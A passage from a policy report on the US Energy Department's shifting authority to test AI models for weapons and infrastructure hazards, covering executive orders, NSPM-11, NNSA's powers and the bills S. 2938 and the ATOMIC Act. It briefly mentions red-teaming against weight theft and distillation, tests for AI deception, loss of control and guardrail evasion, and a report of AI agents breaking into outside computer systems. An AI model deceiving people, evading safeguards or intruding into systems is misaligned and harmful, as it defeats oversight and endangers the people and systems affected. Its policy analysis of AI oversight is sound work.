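Neither of the strategy's two lists of national security work includes testing models for chemical or biological hazards. On an undated web page, the Department of Energy says it coordinates with the rest of the government on assessments of those threats. That is vaguer than its claim on the same page that it leads the nuclear tests.

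The review had a more visible effect on how DOE manages its own use of AI. Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI. By October 2025, DOE was writing its internal rules to match the replacement guidance. Those rules cover matters such as human oversight of DOE's own systems and have little to do with testing commercial chatbots for weapons knowledge.

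### The coordinating office

The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which DOE had set up under Biden's order, still existed more than eight months after the rescission. In the October 2025 strategy, DOE named the office as one of three leaders of AI governance in the department, along with the chief information officer's staff and the Chief AI Officer.

That role mostly covered compliance, privacy and data, and it was shared. DOE had made an AI Governance Board its main forum for coordination, saying it preferred a board to "a dedicated, singular office". This arrangement would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for hazard testing, since NNSA, CESER and the laboratories each ran their own part.

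A month later, Trump allowed the Secretary of Energy to name a senior political appointee to run the Genesis Mission, a much larger AI programme, day to day. That appointee could have more influence over DOE's AI work than an office whose founding order is no longer in force.

### The Action Plan's division of labour

The Action Plan moved the lead on testing to the Department of Commerce. It recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, "led by CAISI" and in collaboration with "other agencies with relevant expertise in CBRNE and cyber risks". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. DOE has such expertise, but the plan did not name it in that recommendation or, as NSM-25 did, reserve nuclear testing for it.

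Several neighbouring recommendations did name DOE. It was to help develop the science of measuring AI models, alongside Commerce's standards institute and the National Science Foundation. It was also to help organise a hackathon for academics to look for security flaws and other weaknesses in AI systems, and to recruit leading AI researchers so that the government could keep offering "cutting-edge evaluations".

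Another recommendation was for DOE and the National Science Foundation to invest in "AI testbeds for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings". The order also used the word "testbeds", but for a different purpose. The recommended testbeds were meant to help researchers bring new products to market in areas such as farming, transport and healthcare. Researchers might use one to test whether an AI system can safely manage a hospital's supplies, but they would not normally use it to test whether the system can help someone make a nerve agent.

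All of these were recommended actions, with no deadlines or penalties. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) lists the section on evaluating frontier models first among the parts that excited Bullock and his colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock also warned that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did with it. Two of the later orders and memoranda directly concern DOE, and both are mainly about using AI.

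### The Genesis Mission and the money

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 through *Executive Order 14363* (White House, 2025). The order requires DOE to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and to use it on at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The mission resembles FASST, a programme DOE proposed to Congress under Biden.

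The new order gave DOE 270 days, the same period that section 4.1(b) had set, to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability" for at least one of the challenges. That deadline fell on 21 August 2026. The order did not require DOE to test anyone's model for hazards.

The "Evaluation and Reporting" section of the Genesis Mission order of November 2025 requires the Secretary of Energy to tell the President each year how well the mission's AI platform works, who uses it and what discoveries it has produced. The first report is due by 24 November 2026. This duty to report on scientific AI is firmer than any DOE had to report on dangerous AI under Biden's order.

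Genesis could still make testing easier. DOE has to develop standard agreements for sharing data and models with companies and set strict rules for vetting users. If a developer has already placed a model on a secure DOE system for scientific work, NNSA may need less time to arrange a test. The developer would have to agree to the test, because permission to run a model for fusion research doesn't automatically cover attempts to extract weapons information from it.

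NNSA responded within a week by asking companies, universities and others for ideas on developing AI for classified work, preparing data, improving models and forming partnerships (NNSA, 2025). The request mentioned speeding up the development of nuclear weapons and improving nonproliferation, but its main topics did not include testing outside models for hazards.

Funding has moved in the same direction. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that July on a White House plan to invest $5 billion in Genesis across several agencies, and said that DOE had selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains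 that Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". That article covers another scientific project, in which DOE is putting more than $500 million over five years into cell research.

Energy-sector testing has a clearer place in the budget than hazard testing. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* reports that DOE included CESER's AI-FORTS programme in its fiscal 2027 budget request and planned to shift its cybersecurity research towards AI. The article dates the programme's launch to 2024, so it began under Biden and continued after the change of president. However, a budget request does not guarantee funding, and AI-FORTS covers defensive tools as well as tests.

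As under Biden, these figures do not show how much DOE spends on testing models for weapons hazards. Staffing is equally hard to measure. In the workforce chapter of its 2025 strategy, DOE said it was prioritizing hiring machine-learning engineers, data scientists and cybersecurity experts, but it set no hiring targets and assigned none of them to red-teaming.

### What NSPM-11 tells DOE to do

In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the text of NSPM-11, a single sentence "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The rest mostly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should obtain AI and make sure that it works. DOE's tasks that come closest to testing are these:

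- **A test range, by 3 September 2026.** DOE was to help write a roadmap for secure computing that should include "an AI test range for national security use cases", if Congress provides the money.
- **Red-teaming with companies, by 3 October 2026.** DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These may include "joint AI red-team exercises".
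- **Shared models, by 3 October 2026.** The same agencies were to start exchanging data and models for common national security uses.
- **Genesis, with no date.** DOE was to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions.

None of these amounts to a duty to find out whether a model can produce a nuclear, biological or chemical hazard. The public text does not mention NNSA or contain the word "nuclear".

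The red-teaming clause is the most promising, but its stated purpose is to secure AI against theft and attack. One such threat is distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A red-teaming exercise might test whether an intruder could steal a model's weights without testing what the thief could then do with them. DOE and a company could agree to test both, but the word "may" makes this optional.

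The purpose of the test range is similarly ambiguous. "Use cases" usually means jobs that the government wants AI to do, such as sorting satellite images, but staff could also run hazard tests on the same machines, and a high-security range would suit those tests well. The memorandum also requires standard methods for testing AI in national security, but it assigns that work to the NSA director, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence, not to DOE.

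A nuclear duty could be hidden only in the classified annex that Trump promised within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex could give NNSA the same job as before, or a larger one. But Biden had published NNSA's instructions in NSM-25 without revealing anything about weapons, so the existence of such a duty did not need to be secret, and an outsider has no good reason to assume that the annex contains it.

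NSPM-11 also ended the yearly assessment that NSM-25 required DOE to send the President. Trump replaced NSM-25 about six weeks before the second assessment was due, so DOE may have had to write only one.

Another clause could affect which companies NNSA can work with. Trump told agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to restrict the government's use of AI. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it has refused to drop its limits on military and surveillance use. However, agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for "test and evaluation arrangements". DOE could use such an exception to keep testing Claude even if it had to stop using the model for other work.

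### The authority behind NNSA's tests now

NNSA can test a model without a presidential order if the developer is willing to provide it. The law that created NNSA, 50 USC 2401, makes reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction part of its mission. The Atomic Energy Act makes DOE responsible for controlling Restricted Data, so DOE has a direct interest in whether a model can produce such data. Congress also funds NNSA's nonproliferation work each year.

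These laws allow NNSA to test models but do not mention AI, set a timetable or require a report. An Energy Secretary who thought the tests were a poor use of scientists' time could end them with a memo. The table applies the same comparison to the rest of DOE's work. DOE already had the statutory powers in the last column before 2025, but at that time it also had presidential instructions.

| Strand of work | Basis before 20 January 2025 | Basis in October 2026 |
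|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, radiological and nonproliferation tests | Order 14110, and NSM-25 for nuclear and radiological risks | DOE's and NNSA's statutory powers |
| Chemical and biological tests | Order 14110, and NSM-25 for classified tests | DOE's general powers, with optional work alongside CAISI |
| Energy and infrastructure tests | Order 14110 | DOE's statutory role in energy security |
| Guardrails | Order 14110 | Voluntary work with developers |
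| Hardware testbeds | DOE's research powers, with Order 14110 as a further reason | The same powers, with Order 14363 where Genesis uses the machines |
| Joint testing with other agencies | NSM-25 and voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements, and NSPM-11 for exercises with companies |
| Coordinating office | Order 14110, section 5.2(g)(v) | The Secretary's power to organise the department (DOE last listed the office in October 2025) |

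Energy testing lost its presidential mandate first, yet it has since produced the most visible results, Mjölnir and Stormbreaker. Nuclear testing kept its mandate until June 2026, but public evidence of the testing stops earlier that year. Secrecy explains some of this difference. The difference also suggests that a mandate matters less than having an office with its own budget and customers who want its product, as CESER has among utilities.

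### Attempts to write the duty into law

A statute would survive a change of president. The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 lapsed without becoming law, and members of Congress have since introduced two bills that would give DOE a testing programme.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the first bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It would give DOE 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program covering any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the general threshold Biden used for company reports. The bill has no lower threshold for models trained on biological data, so it would miss small specialised models that might help someone design a pathogen.

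The bill would require developers to take part and, if the Secretary asked, to hand over a system's code, training data and weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes AI's risks as growing "unchecked and underreported".

The bill would solve the problem of access that section 4.1(b) left open. A company could not deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme and supplying what DOE requested. But the bill sets no pass mark. DOE would give the company a report on the risks, and the company could apparently release the model whatever the report found. The results would mainly serve to advise Congress. DOE would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days. It would also have to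 propose ways to prevent or manage the development of artificial superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

The list of dangers also differs from the order's. DOE would test for loss of human control, deception by AI systems, threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs. The list does not name nuclear, biological or chemical hazards, though they would fit under use as a weapon. DOE has little obvious expertise in labour markets, and a programme that had to cover all these dangers could neglect the weapons tests for which its laboratories are best suited.

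The bill would again give DOE a short deadline without authorising any money. This time DOE would also hold highly valuable model weights, and the bill does not set out how to protect them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The second bill, H.R. 9965, is narrower. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026. NNSA would run the programme under the Energy Secretary. The national laboratories would test advanced systems for problems such as revealing sensitive nuclear information, getting past safety guardrails and deceiving people, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

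*Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, from the Utah radio station KDXU, describes more of the terms. The bill would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. They would have to give evaluators secure access and technical information, with protection for trade secrets. DOE would report to Congress within a year and annually after that, for seven years.

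A threshold based on spending is easier to check than one based on computing power, because investors and accountants already track spending. But it exempts small companies, including any that release a capable open-weight model built cheaply on someone else's work. That may be acceptable at first for nuclear risks, since the largest developers generally have the most capable models, but the gap would grow as powerful models became cheaper to make.

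Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government were already evaluating AI's risks to highly classified information, "like nuclear information". Her bill would formalise a team to do it. Her remark suggests that some of this work was still under way two months after Trump replaced NSM-25, though she did not name NNSA, a model or a test. Since people were already doing the work, the bill would mainly ensure that they continued, an assurance the revocation had removed.

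Both bills compete with proposals that leave DOE out. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also restrict or suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would be stronger than any in either DOE bill.

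Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on S. 2938 in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax.
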